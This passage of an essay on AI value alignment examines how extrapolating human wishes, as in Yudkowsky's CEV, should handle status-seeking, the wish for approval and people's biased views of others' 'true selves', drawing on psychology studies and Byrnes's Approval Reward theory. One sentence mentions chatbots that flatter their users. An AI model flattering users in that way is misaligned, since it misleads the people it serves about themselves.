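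Yudkowsky admits that he can't show why his wish for real partners should bind someone who doesn't share it. He describes a friend who said he wanted to spend a million years having sex with artificial lovers. When told he would get bored, the friend said he would modify his brain to prevent that. The modification would have made his choice stable by removing the feeling most likely to change his mind. About two years later, with his brain unmodified, he no longer wanted to spend a million years that way.

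## Status-seeking: a drive that cannot be satisfied for everyone

People who seek status want, at least in part, to rank above others, which is possible only if someone else ranks lower. A capable AI could therefore feed everyone who was hungry but could not put everyone at the top. How extrapolation should treat the drive for status depends on how much of it is this desire to rank above others.

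### What people want when they want status

In everyday speech "status" covers money, power, fame and popularity. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines it more narrowly, as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give someone who seems able to help them reach their goals. A woman who speaks well in public has status among colleagues who ask her advice before a speech. A manager who got his job through nepotism may have power over his staff but no status among them. A well-liked friend may also lack status, since people can be fond of someone without looking up to them.

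Several well-known lists of basic human motives leave out status, and some psychologists think people want it only to be accepted. Anderson and colleagues therefore set four requirements for a fundamental motive. Satisfying it must affect long-term well-being and health as well as passing moods. It must also drive many kinds of behaviour, not be a by-product of another motive, and appear across cultures, ages and personalities. They conclude that the desire for status meets all four requirements.

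Much of the evidence links status to happiness. In studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, a person one standard deviation higher in status was on average 0.45 standard deviations higher in well-being. Status still predicted well-being after the researchers allowed for how accepted and liked people felt. Business students became happier if they gained status when they moved from their course to a job, and less happy if they lost it. Happy people may find it easier to win respect, which would explain part of this link, but an experiment suggests that status also affects well-being. People who imagined talking to someone with much less respect and influence than themselves reported higher well-being than those who imagined talking to someone with much more.

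The largest study in the review, by Tay and Diener, covered more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. Feeling respected predicted people's positive and negative feelings better than any other need it measured. But the researchers asked whether people felt treated with respect and proud of something, and everyone could say yes to both. The result is evidence that people want respect, but much weaker evidence that they want more of it than their neighbours.

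People can also reach a high position by frightening others. In *The Psychology of Social Status* (2014), Cheng and Tracy distinguish dominance, which works through fear, from prestige, which works through respect. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2022) write that rank is "granted as well as grabbed". Anderson and colleagues leave dominance out of their review, and say that few scholars, if any, have proposed a fundamental need to gain influence through fear.

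Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's social drives to help design safe AI, doubts that people have an innate drive to lead. He suggests instead that they have one drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared. People who satisfy either drive often end up making the decisions, so an observer might think they had wanted to lead all along.

In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes argues for the first drive on the grounds that children seek admiration early and most people can't stop caring about it even when nothing else depends on it. He also has the impression that some high-functioning sociopaths readily make others pity them, which gets them favours but makes them less admired. This might be how people behave without the drive, though such sociopaths differ from other people in many ways. Byrnes has since withdrawn much of the post and now attributes the wish for admiration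 to a broader signal he calls Approval Reward. But he says he is more confident than ever that the wish has an innate basis.

If Byrnes is right, an extrapolation could treat the drive to be admired differently from the drive to be feared. Admiring Fred does not prevent anyone from admiring Steve too. The drive to be feared can be satisfied only if someone is afraid, so it faces the same objections as the pleasure Fred's cousin takes in hating Steve.

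### Why ranks cannot all rise

A positional good is one whose value to a person depends on others having less of it, and rank is the clearest example. Rank n people from first to last, without ties. Their ranks add up to

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

so the average rank is (n + 1)/2. For 100 people it is 50.5, however rich, clever or kind they all become. If Fred climbs from 60th to 40th he gains 20 places, and the 20 people he overtakes lose one place each.

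This limit would remain after almost any advance in technology. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world in which people can have virtually anything they want at once. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a discussion of the book, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel names positional goods, such as coming first in a contest, as one of two important exceptions. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* cites the economist Fred Hirsch's 1977 argument that as people get richer, more of what they want is positional, so they spend more time competing for it and its price rises. The article predicts that people will still enjoy surpassing one another even after AI has surpassed them all. *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) warns that rich societies may be less peaceful than many assume if such contests overrun them.

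Only one person can be first in a ranking, but people differ in how much they care about their rank. If Ann badly wants to be first and Bob doesn't mind being last, ranking Ann above Bob satisfies both, while the reverse would make Ann miserable. An AI could do some good by giving higher ranks to the people who care most about them, but less if most people are like Ann.

### How much people care about being ahead

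In *Is more always better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked 257 staff, faculty members and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between pairs of imaginary worlds. In one pair, the first world was one where you earn $50,000 and other people earn $25,000, and the second was one where you earn $100,000 and other people earn $200,000. Harvard Magazine reported that 48% chose the world in which they were poorer but earned more than others.

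The answers depended on the good. According to *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the goods in which people most wanted to be ahead of others, and they cared least about being ahead in vacation time. Health and safety ranked near the bottom in the same researchers' 2005 follow-up. This makes sense if people value looks largely for what they gain by looking better than others, while a two-week holiday is restful even if the neighbours get three.

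*Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany. Respondents chose between earning €3,000 a month while others earned €2,000 and earning €4,000 while others earned €6,000. Only 32.8% chose to be ahead, although it cost them a quarter of their income rather than half. The German survey also let people say they had no preference, which may account for some of the difference. The order of the goods was similar. 25.3% chose to be ahead in leisure and 16.4% in having less debt, and a child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose to be ahead of others than to have more in absolute terms. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to want to be ahead in everything except debt, which suggests that the questions measure what they are meant to.

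Other surveys gave less clear results. *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (2005) found that people cared about their relative position even for vacation and insurance, and about the absolute quality of their cars and housing. Mageli (2021), in *Levels and Subjects*, gave 1,119 Americans a third option, where everyone had the same. Without that option, someone who only hates being behind has to choose a world where other people are behind. Answers about income also changed with the size of the incomes in the question, so no single percentage describes how competitive people are.

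*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* rejects the survey evidence altogether and argues that people's choices show that they care about real income. Migration supports this, since many people move to countries where they will be richer than before but near the bottom of the income distribution. Their choice shows only that real income mattered more to them than rank, and rank may still have mattered a good deal.

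All these questions concern money and other goods that can bring status. Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, asked about status directly. They described it to 715 Americans as a score from 1 to 7, and offered each of them a choice between two groups. In the first, the participant's status was 5 and everyone else's averaged 6. The second was one of the following:

| Your status | Everyone else's average | Chose this over 5 among 6s |
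|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 4.00 | 75% |
| 4.75 | 4.00 | 66% |
| 4.50 | 4.00 | 64% |
| 4.08 | 4.00 | 53% |
| 3.67 | 4.00 | 44% |
| 3.50 | 4.00 | 31% |
| 3.33 | 4.00 | 27% |

Anderson and Hildreth estimate that people gave relative status a weight of 0.52, where 0 means caring only about one's own score and 1 means caring only about how it compares with others' scores. The first row is the most troubling for anyone who wants to extrapolate these wishes. Three quarters of the people given that choice picked the group where everyone else got less respect, even though their own score was the same in both groups.

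In a laboratory experiment, Anderson and Hildreth gave 226 students made-up status scores and told them that the members of their group had rated one another. Students with a 6 felt better when the others had 4s than when everyone had a 6, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. Students in a group of 6s felt no better than students in a group of 4s, and Anderson and Hildreth conclude that only relative status mattered to the students.

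The experiment itself may have caused some of this. The students believed the ratings would decide who led the next exercise, so a 6 was worth little if everyone had one. A high score from people who give everybody high scores is also poor evidence of respect. The students might have felt differently after a year among colleagues who really respected them all.

### Removing the drive

One way to avoid the conflict over rank is to stop wanting it. A post on Econlib (2005), an economics site, argues that it is more important to curb people's lust for status than their lust for goods, because trade can leave everybody better off, whereas one person's gain in status usually comes at other people's expense. The post adds that status-seekers often deceive themselves about their motives. If so, many of them would recognise those motives under Arbital's version of CEV, which includes self-knowledge.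 The 2004 clause about the people we wished we were might then remove their desire for status, since plenty of people wish they were less envious.

Knowing the facts would probably not remove the drive for status. Unlike revenge, which seems to disappoint those who take it, respect seems to make people happier, so a fully informed Fred has no reason to think he was wrong to want it. He might still prefer to have it without craving it. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) found that seeing one's own status as high was good for psychological health, but aspiring to high status was not. Perhaps aspiring makes people anxious, in which case Fred would do well to lose the aspiration. But if anxious people aspire more, losing it might not help him.

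Even someone who wanted to be rid of the drive for status might hesitate to give it up first. If 90 people out of 100 gave it up, the other ten would find it easier to get into positions of influence, and the 90 might come to regret leaving those positions to them. The Economist reports that Bostrom counts some types of competition as failures. For example, two lawyers who work every weekend to outdo each other end up ranked as they would have been if both had stayed at home. Each would gladly stop if the other did. An AI that extrapolated them separately might conclude that both wanted to go on, but it could reach a different conclusion if it extrapolated them as having grown up together.

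Removing the drive would also harm people who never competed with anyone. In a reply recorded in the Econlib post, the economist Tyler Cowen cited Thomas More's argument that people's need for approval helps society. Mahadevan and colleagues (2022) suggest that deferring to high-ranking people helped our ancestors learn from them. An idealised person could work out whom to learn from without feeling awe, but a fourteen-year-old might not bother to learn the violin without someone to impress.

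Anderson and Hildreth suggest a gentler version, making status matter less to people's well-being, for example through exercises in which people affirm what they value in themselves. This would leave the ranks and the drive in place but make coming 80th less painful.

### Turning it toward help

Alternatively, improved people might still want to gain status, but by being useful. This would change human nature less than removing the drive, because prestige already works partly in this way. Anderson and colleagues report that people give status to someone who seems both competent and willing to use that competence for others. But people also admire confident but incompetent people, so someone can gain prestige by merely looking helpful.

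More knowledge would shrink that loophole. If everybody could tell who had actually helped, the surest way to win admiration would be to help. Some people would still lose the competition for status, but the competition would benefit others. When two donors try to outgive each other, one of them must lose, but the hospital receives both donations. Two men competing to be the more frightening produce no such benefit, so dominance is the part of the drive that people would give up if they knew more.

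Most people would probably endorse the change, since few would say they hoped to be admired for nothing. A culture in which people could earn respect only by being of service might be admirable, but it might also be rather dull, because nobody would be admired for things that don't help others much, such as beauty, daring or mimicry.

The prestige people get from helping others could also disappear when it was most needed. If an AI gives better advice than any person and teaches the violin better than any teacher, nobody needs another person's help with these things. People could still help one another in ways that depend on who is doing it, as when an old friend visits someone in hospital, but that kind of help mostly makes people loved rather than looked up to.

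### Multiplying the contests

Yudkowsky prefers to start with people's surroundings. His essay *Dunbar's Function*, dated 31 December 2008 in a later repost, starts from Robin Dunbar's calculation that humans would live in groups of about 150. Dunbar extended a trend among primates, in which species with a relatively larger neocortex (the outer part of the brain) live in larger groups. Yudkowsky thinks the exact number is "more or less bogus", and says a close-knit band of hunter-gatherers would usually have 30 to 50 members. But he accepts the general point that people now live in a far larger world than their minds are suited to. They hear daily about people who are much richer or better looking, as if those people lived next door.

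He writes that it would be easier to find something important to be the best at in a world the size of a band. He agrees that constant comparison is among the least pleasant parts of human nature. He also thinks that deep changes to human emotions should come slowly, and that this is a reason to look at the environment too.

Splitting 100 people into ten separate groups of ten shows what could change:

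| | One ranking of 100 | Ten rankings of ten |
|---|---|---|
| People in first place | 1 | 10 |
| Average rank | 50.5 | 5.5 |
| Average number of people above you | 49.5 | 4.5 |
| Average share of your rivals who are above you | 50% | 50% |

In a group a tenth the size, someone who wants to be first has ten times the chance, and someone who hates having many people above them is much better off. But someone who wants to be in the top half gains nothing on average, because half of any group is in the bottom half. Whether smaller groups help therefore depends on which of these things people care about, and we can't learn that from surveys that give only an average for "others".

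More people can be satisfied with their status when contests overlap. Suppose the same 100 people take part in ten activities, and skill at one is unrelated to skill at another. The average rank in each activity is still 50.5, but the average person's best rank is about tenth. If everyone cares most about what they do best, nearly everyone can feel that they are doing well. Anderson and Hildreth describe a scientific team like this, in which members defer to the best theorist on hypotheses, the best statistician on data and the best writer on the paper. They consider such equality possible but extraordinarily rare. In practice, some people are good at most things and others at few, and groups tend to care about some activities more than others.

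Inventing activities just to have something to win would not help either. Yudkowsky says that being the best at playing tennis with a football would be easier than being the best at Go, but "a tad… artificial". He calls a specialisation natural if it would arise even without many people looking for a way to stand out. Physics, for example, has split into fields because nobody can master all of it, and other people have reason to respect the work of a physicist who leads one of those fields.

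Small contests also satisfy people only if they don't pay too much attention to the larger one. The best singer in a village may be content until she hears a recording from the city. If she "knew more", she would know about every better singer alive, and she might then want to compete with them or stop enjoying being the best in the village. A commenter on the essay describes something similar among academics. Many specialise until their field is small enough for them to stand out, but the stars he knows best compare themselves only with other high achievers. People like that would still see a single ranking, however they were divided into small groups.

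### Artificial admirers

An AI could also fill the lower places with artificial rivals instead of people. If it gave each of 100 people 99 rivals who always lost and always showed admiration for the winner, each person would rank first out of 100. The rule about averages would still hold because the 9,900 rivals would take all the other places. This would make matters far worse if the rivals had minds and disliked losing. Rivals without minds would not suffer, but they also could not actually admire anyone.

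Artificial admirers might still satisfy the drive. Byrnes thinks that merely imagining someone's admiration can be rewarding, even when the idea would not stand up to reflection, which may be part of the appeal of chatbots that flatter their users. He also gives two reasons why the pleasure might fade. People may get used to a steady level of admiration and respond only to more. He has also come to think that admiration matters most when it comes from someone who seems important, so that dealing with them feels consequential. An admirer who would approve of anything Fred did could not disappoint him, and may soon bore him. A designer could build admirers who were harder to please, but Fred would then sometimes fail to win their approval, which is what they were meant to prevent.

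The arrangement would not give Fred status as Anderson and colleagues define it, because deference has to be voluntary and these admirers could not have withheld theirs. Smith, reviewing *Deep Utopia*, illustrates the scarcity of status with Groucho Marx's refusal to join any club that would accept him. The joke applies even better here, since being admitted to a club is no compliment if the club had no power to refuse.

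A defender could say that Fred's objection is a prejudice, since he enjoys novels even though the characters do not exist, and he may enjoy beating a computer at chess. That is a fair defence of artificial rivals as entertainment, but Fred can enjoy beating the computer while knowing that it isn't impressed. If he wants people to think well of him, then with full information he would learn that no people do, much as he would learn that the diamond was in the other box. An extrapolated Fred might therefore turn down the applause, even if he still asked for the chess computer.

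### Whether a wish to outrank others can count

CEV acts on wishes that agree, but wishes for the same top place conflict by definition. Suppose 100 people each want to be first, and each has one vote. "Fred comes first" gets one vote for and 99 against, a total of −98, and the total is the same for everybody else. No outcome has more than one supporter, so the AI has no reason to arrange for anyone in particular to win. The case of the Reds and Blues is different, because each side's wish to flourish could outweigh the other side's hatred.

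All 100 runners may want a race with fair rules and a winner, even though 99 of them will be disappointed by the result. That wish is coherent, so the AI need not abolish the contest. It can protect the race and leave the result to the runners, as in Arbital's example of letting people choose their own pizza toppings. The same 100 people might also agree that nobody should be despised. Everyone can have this basic respect because it is not a rank.

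Harder cases arise when people compete for things that others need. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, the economist Robert Frank argues that such contests often do large and tangible harm to people who are ill-equipped to avoid it. For example, when some families pay more for houses near the best schools, other families have to pay more too or accept a worse school. This matters because, on a liberal view like John Stuart Mill's, hurt feelings alone would not be enough to justify restraining the winners. Frank's remedy resembles a charge on pollution. It lets people go on competing but makes them pay for some of the harm to others. An AI could similarly give some weight to the wish to outrank people while also weighing the harm to everyone else.

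Some would go further and not count the wish at all. The people who chose having 5 when others have 4 over having 5 when others have 6 had nothing to gain except other people's lower standing, and it is hard to see why an AI should help them get it. But a rule against all comparative wishes would exclude much that people value. A mathematician may want to be the first to prove a theorem, and tennis is hardly worth playing against someone who doesn't care about winning.

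Idealised extrapolation could partly address status-seeking by asking what would remain of a wish if nobody else had to lose. A woman who wants to run a marathon in under three hours can be satisfied even if everyone else does it too. A mathematician who wants to be first to prove a theorem would keep the pleasure of understanding the proof but lose that of being first, and some mathematicians would feel they had lost the greater pleasure.

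The tennis players need a different answer, because one of them does have to lose. The key difference seems to be that both agreed to play. Each adopts the wish to win for an hour and can drop it afterwards, and the loser may have enjoyed the match as much as the winner. The man who wants a bigger house than his neighbours is competing with people who never agreed to compete. An AI could therefore give weight to the wish to win against willing opponents and little or none to the wish to have inferiors. The line between the two won't always be clear, since many people join contests at work or school only because they have little choice.

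Yudkowsky's question of whether Fred wants a particular desire included in his volition also helps, because Fred's answer can depend on the decision being made. If he plays chess, he may want the AI to count his wish to win when it works out how much he would like to practise, but he would probably be ashamed if the AI counted that wish when deciding how much time to put on his opponent's clock.

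## The wish for approval and the source of our ideals

Fred is judging his own desires when he is ashamed of wanting less time on his opponent's clock, or when he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. CEV relies on such judgements to work out which drives an improved Fred would keep. Steven Byrnes thinks most of these judgements come from another drive, the wish for approval. If he is right, Fred has no standard independent of his drives and is using one of them to judge the rest.

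### From Zoe's approval to a person's values

Approval Reward is Byrnes's name for a proposed innate brain signal that rewards people when others approve of them, or when they imagine that others do. He starts from the idea that brains learn by reinforcement. Eating when hungry produces a reward, pain produces the opposite, and people come to want what has brought rewards. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he adds other people's feelings to the things that produce these signals. Suppose someone is talking to Zoe and each is paying attention to the other. It feels good if Zoe seems pleased and bad if she seems displeased, so the person wants Zoe to like them and what they are doing. The effect is strongest with friends and with people they admire.

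Imagining Zoe's pleasure gives a person a weaker dose of the same reward, which they can get at any moment by thinking briefly about how they would look to her. Byrnes suspects that people do this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing, and that this is what we call pride. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans can feel proud of his own pair while alone in his bedroom, or ashamed if he imagines his friends laughing at them.

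Byrnes then separates thoughts about things from thoughts about oneself. A man who notices a pain in his knee is thinking about the pain, but when he thinks of himself as someone with a bad knee, he is partly seeing himself as another person would. Thoughts about himself tend to feel good or bad according to what his friends would think. Desires work the same way, so he may find the thought of a cigarette pleasant and the thought of being a smoker unpleasant.

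If our ideals come from the wish for approval, that wish would also sort our desires into values and urges. Byrnes imagines wanting both to read in bed and to walk alone outdoors. If his friends and idols loved the outdoors and found books embarrassing, he would think of the walk as what he really wanted, and complain that his addiction to a silly book had kept him in. If they admired the well-read, he would count reading as one of his values and blame the walk on restlessness. He has the same two desires in both cases, but his company affects which one he calls an urge, and therefore which one he fights with willpower and would weaken with drugs or therapy if he could.

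Byrnes thinks that urges and desires both come from innate rewards. Approval Reward is the main source of the desires people endorse, and the other rewards, such as the one for eating, mostly produce urges. He disagrees with a funder of AI safety work who told him that urges come from human nature and desires from reason.

Byrnes allows that some second-order desires have other sources. A diabetic who wants to see his grandchildren grow up has a reason to wish he wanted less cake, even if nobody will ever know. Byrnes expects an agent without Approval Reward to have mainly practical second-order desires like this. An agent that wanted to cure cancer would want to keep that desire, because losing it would make a cure less likely. Reflection would make such an agent better at getting what it already wanted, but would change its wants very little. People can turn against a drive altogether when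 they reflect on it, and Byrnes thinks they usually do so because they can imagine someone disapproving of it.

### How good the evidence is

Most of Byrnes's evidence is everyday experience. When someone important to him praises one of his blog posts, he feels a strong urge to reread it, which is a waste of time. He now thinks he does this because he is imagining his admirer reading along. He also points to "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate the money. Outsiders tend to assume that people who say they are doing this really want the salary, and he suggests that the practice became more common because a community formed that admired it. Another example is that thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

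Approval probably plays a part in all of these. But communities also give people arguments and information, and a thirteen-year-old may copy older teenagers because they know more about being a teenager. None of the examples shows that a single signal lies behind both a person's wish for praise and their opinion of their own desires. Byrnes attributes the signal to a circuit centred on the hypothalamus, but he says its cells are hypothetical and, as far as he knows, nobody has found them. He also says there was no particular reason to expect one circuit rather than several.

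He now counts the drive to feel liked or admired as one effect of Approval Reward, along with seeking credit, avoiding blame and following norms. In *Social status part 2/2*, he had treated it as a separate drive. He also used to attribute people's flattering pictures of themselves to wishful thinking, because it would be nice to have admirable traits, but he now attributes them to seeing oneself from the outside.

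One reader objected that Approval Reward explains why people follow norms better than why they punish others for breaking them. Punishing a liar impresses people who value honesty only if they already see punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes answered with a story. Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents have to pick one, so Alice gets angry with Beth for making her evening worse. Everyone sees quarrels like this and learns that anger is a sign of what a person cares about. Carol can then impress Doris, who values honesty, by getting angry with Ella for lying.

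Byrnes admits that he has not worked out in detail how Alice comes to treat Beth as an enemy, but his answer matters for extrapolation because it explains how people could be proud of their anger. Fred disowns his hatred of Steve, but Carol may see her anger at Ella as integrity. An AI that made her more like the person she wished she were might therefore make her angrier.

Another reader said she felt almost no guilt but was acutely sensitive to other people's opinions of her. If guilt comes from the same signal as the wish for approval, she should feel plenty of it. Byrnes guessed, with little confidence, that she felt guilt without noticing it, since she also had trouble recognising her emotions. She thought this was only part of the explanation. He may be right, but if unnoticed guilt supports the theory as well as ordinary guilt does, reports like hers cannot test it.

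A rival theory does not rely on approval. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* asks whether the motivation to follow norms is psychologically primitive, meaning that it does not derive from another motive. On this theory, people have mental machinery, much of it fast and automatic, for learning the rules around them, following them and punishing those who break them. Someone could then feel that lying is wrong without imagining anyone's approval.

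If Byrnes is right, many of a man's values should weaken when he loses all interest in what others think, whereas if the motivation is primitive, they should last. Even if they do last, that is only partly reassuring for extrapolation, because he would still have picked up his rules from whoever happened to live near him.

### Choosing an audience

A commenter on Byrnes's essay reports changing their values by changing whose approval they imagined. They say they used to be "pathologically selfless", then replaced the person they usually imagined with a fictional type of character they had chosen. They began to feel proud of doing things for their own benefit, which had almost never happened before, and stopped reacting to the deaths of people they loved. They call the result a mess, though not a complete failure.

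This is one anonymous report, and the change may have had other causes, but Byrnes's theory would predict such a change. If it can happen, it is a problem for Arbital's version of CEV, which may make people better at modifying themselves. Suppose the idealised Fred can choose whose approval to imagine. He will be ashamed of his hatred if he imagines a gentle audience, but if he imagines people like his cousin, he may be ashamed that he ever hoped to lose it. He would presumably choose the people he already admires, but he may admire them because of whose approval he grew up wanting.

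People already choose their audiences in less drastic ways. Byrnes observes that someone whose friends disapprove of their interests may drift away and make new friends, and that powerful people surround themselves with flunkies because it feels nice. Growing up farther together, as the 2004 formula describes, might protect Fred from flattery if it kept him among people who were free to criticise him, but it would also expose him to their approval for much longer.

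Fred keeps his ideal after he stops believing in celestial beings, but it may still depend on his upbringing among people who admired them. If those people had told him about a warrior who never forgave an insult, he might now hope to hate Steve more.

### Morality as a contest

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, worries about where most people get their ideals. In *Morality is Scary* (2021), he says that many AI researchers imagine people as unsure about morality and willing to correct their views by thinking, but that this is true of only a small fraction of humanity. To explain the rest, he draws on *The Status Game*, in which the journalist Will Storr says that people display virtue to gain status and that each group has its own idea of what counts as virtue. A group's rules then feel like facts to its members, however strange they look to outsiders.

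Dai suggests that people seldom talk about this because admitting to holding a moral view for status would itself lower their status. A critic objected that, by this reasoning, both talking about status and not talking about it would be evidence for the theory. Dai agreed that the critic was right to be wary, and said he relied mainly on how people behave. He thinks status helps explain why moralities differ so much between communities, and why some communities become extreme without any apparent new evidence or argument. Both of these happen, but people could also adopt different moralities by copying their neighbours, without competing with them.

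Whether people want approval or status makes little difference in ordinary life, but it could matter much more under extrapolation. Byrnes considers someone who brings Zoe good news. On one theory, this person looks forward to Zoe thinking more highly of them afterwards. Byrnes prefers to say that Zoe's happiness is rewarding in itself at that moment, and that any gain in prestige is incidental. He calls the dispute minor because both theories predict much the same behaviour. Under extrapolation, people who wanted only Zoe's approval might be content once they had plenty of it, since she can be pleased with everybody. People who wanted more of it than their rivals would go on competing.

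A made-up example shows how extrapolation could then make things worse. Suppose that Fred's islanders admire fasting, and that they fast for two days a month on average. Each year everybody tries to stand out by fasting for one day more than the last average, but hunger pulls them back by a quarter of that average. If this year's average is x days, next year's will be

x + 1 − x/4

The average rises from 2 days to 2.5, then to about 2.9, and levels off at 4. If the islanders wish they were less greedy, and the extrapolation therefore halves the pull of their hunger, the average levels off at 8 days instead. If the extrapolation removes the pull of hunger entirely, the average rises by a day every year until people starve.

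The islanders disown their hunger, but it was the only thing limiting their ideal of fasting. Knowing more might provide another limit, since people who understood what long fasts do to the body might stop admiring them. But this knowledge would not limit the ideal if they admired fasting because the harm proved how devoted someone was.

Althaus argues in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that some people's values might be incompatible with an excellent future even after idealisation. He names malevolence and ideological fanaticism as sources of such values. Fanatics are often proud of their ideals and ashamed of their hesitations, so making them more like the people they wish they were could be dangerous.

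However, competition for approval is unlikely to explain all moral conflict. Wendell and Tatalovich (2023), in *Status politics is the origin of morality policy*, link government policy on moral questions to conflicts over status, which fits Dai's view. But they think these conflicts arise most often over sanctity, because sanctity engages people's disgust. If so, people's standards come partly from disgust as well as from the wish for approval.

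### Whether the origin of an ideal matters

An ideal can come from a wish for approval and still be a good one. A girl may learn her multiplication tables to please her teacher, but seven times eight is still 56. People may have begun praising kindness because they wanted kind neighbours, and Fred may have become kind because he liked the praise, but his kindness is just as good for the people he is kind to.

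The analogy with arithmetic is imperfect because the girl can check her answer by counting seven rows of eight apples, while Fred has no obvious way to check his ideals. Yudkowsky replies in *By Which It May Be Judged* that we should not expect to find a standard for checking them written into the universe. His example is comparing the product of two apples and three apples with the number six. The comparison makes sense even though we could not find a six by grinding up the apples, and he thinks moral judgement also compares the world with something outside it. No stone tablet lists what is right. If one did and it recommended cruelty, we would reject it, so we must already be using some other standard.

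This is a good answer to someone who thinks that human ideals are worthless unless the universe endorses them. It does not help Fred choose between human ideals. A Fred who had grown up admiring the unforgiving warrior could give the same speech about apples. (Evolutionary debunking arguments, which Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, bring to the question of AI values, raise a similar doubt about evolved moral beliefs in general.)

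An ideal's origin matters more if nothing else supports the ideal now. Suppose the islanders stop admiring kindness. If Fred promptly loses interest in it, he mostly wanted their admiration. If he keeps taking food to a sick neighbour because the neighbour would otherwise go hungry, he cares about something besides being admired. Byrnes's theory allows for this because it includes a separate Sympathy Reward, which makes the well-being of people we like feel good to us. A taste for baggy jeans has no such support, so it would probably fade when the fashion changed.

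An AI could therefore model Fred with several different sets of admirers, and give more weight to the ideals he kept throughout. But people sometimes need admiration to live up to a worthwhile ideal. A tired nurse may be patient at four in the morning partly because she is proud of being a patient nurse. If her patience disappeared in a model of her without pride, the AI should not conclude that her patience was mere vanity.

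Contests for approval can also reward careful thought. Dai has written that for most of his adult life he has belonged to a community where people gain status by pointing out where others were not careful or sceptical enough. He is grateful for it and thinks its members have been lucky, though he accepts that it may look different from outside. Extrapolation would probably be safer if everyone grew up in a community that admired people for changing their minds on good evidence, but somebody would have to choose that community over others, presumably because they admired it.

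### Finding the good in other people

CEV takes Fred's ideals from Fred, but someone has to interpret them, since people's wishes about themselves are often vague and sometimes conflict. Interpreters may mistake their own values for his. In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) ran three studies of how people decide what someone is really like, deep down. In the first, participants were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they thought morally good than in behaviour they thought bad. In the second, this depended on participants' own moral values, so people who disagreed about what was good also tended to disagree about who someone really was.

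The third study set beliefs against feelings. Some participants read about Mark, a religious man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but was attracted to men. Others read about a Mark who believed that homosexuality was acceptable but had negative feelings about same-sex couples. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to find Mark's true self in whichever part of him accepted homosexuality, and it mattered little whether that part was a belief or a feeling. This suggests that people do not always locate the true self in feelings, or always in considered beliefs.

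Liberals and conservatives read the same few sentences about Mark, so a difference in him cannot explain why they disagreed. This makes it harder to argue that the participants were noticing that good motives really are deeper, perhaps because they last longer.

Later work suggests that the tendency is widespread. De Freitas and colleagues (2018), in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*, found it in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia, with effects of similar size, and also among Americans who had a low opinion of humanity. Choosing interpreters from many countries would bring in a wider range of values, but it probably wouldn't stop the interpreters from reading their own values into other people. Letting everyone interpret themselves wouldn't be enough either. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman (2017), in *The True Self*, conclude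 from the research that people see their own true selves in much the same flattering way.

The tendency also affects how people use the word "value", which Gary Watson used to separate what people value from what they merely want. In *The Ordinary Concept of Valuing* (2009), Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder describe George, who lives in a racist society and believes he should favour his own race. He feels guilty when he harms people of other races, sometimes acts on that guilt and wishes he could be rid of it. In another version, he believes in racial equality but feels a pull towards racism. Participants were more willing to say that the first George valued equality than that the second valued discrimination, although George rejected the pull he felt in both versions.

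Fred's case may have seemed convincing for the same reason. To check, suppose that a second Fred believes pity is a weakness and hopes to become like the warrior who never forgave an insult. He feels sorry for Steve and is ashamed of it. If he lost his pity, he would be horrified to remember that he had once planned to let Steve go. Everything Yudkowsky says in favour of removing the first Fred's hatred also seems to favour removing the second Fred's pity. Readers who want to reply that the pity is the real Fred, as many will, must be relying on their own view of pity, because the second Fred's wishes about himself do not support that reply.

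They may be right about pity, and Huck Finn's case gives some reason to trust a kind impulse over a harsh principle. But an interpreter who keeps the second Fred's pity is no longer just making Fred more the person he wishes he were. An AI could easily do the same without anyone noticing, since it may learn what people are "really like" from human descriptions of one another. As a precaution, its programmers could give it pairs of cases like the two Freds, with only the content of the desires swapped. If it reached different verdicts, they would know it was adding a moral judgement of its own, and could decide whether they wanted it to.

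### Starting from the judgements we have

Fred's standards must therefore have a source, as must those of anyone who tries to correct them. To avoid the circle, Yudkowsky starts from the judgements people make now and asks each improved self the question again, as he does when defining wisdom. Fred may at first admire celestial beings because his parents did, but over many rounds he can notice inconsistencies, learn about other islands, and ask whether his parents had good reasons.

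Someone who thinks there is no neutral starting point can accept all of this and still doubt the result. The Fred who admires the warrior can go through the same rounds, remove inconsistencies, and end up proud of what he has become. If pride comes from imagining the approval of people he admires, his satisfaction with his final values shows only that they suit the people he has come to admire. Byrnes notes a mild version of this loop, in which Approval Reward affects whom people admire, which in turn affects what earns approval. He does not expect the loop to lock people's values in very strongly, and apart from it he sees little in pride itself that would stop their ideals from drifting.

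How much the starting point matters depends on whether people who start with different ideals get closer together as they reflect. Suppose the two Freds differ by ten points on a scale of how forgiving they want to be. If each round of reflection shrinks the gap by a fifth, about one point is left after ten rounds, and it hardly matters which Fred the AI starts with. If each round widens the gap by a fifth, it grows to about 62 points, and whoever picks the starting point largely determines the result.

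If the two Freds agreed, that would support Yudkowsky's view, but they might agree merely because they have the same kind of brain. If people most readily approve of visible sacrifice, both Freds might come to admire sacrifice whether or not it did any good. An AI would need to weaken the approval signal in its models and see whether the Freds still agreed. An ideal that both Freds still held after that would be much safer to act on.

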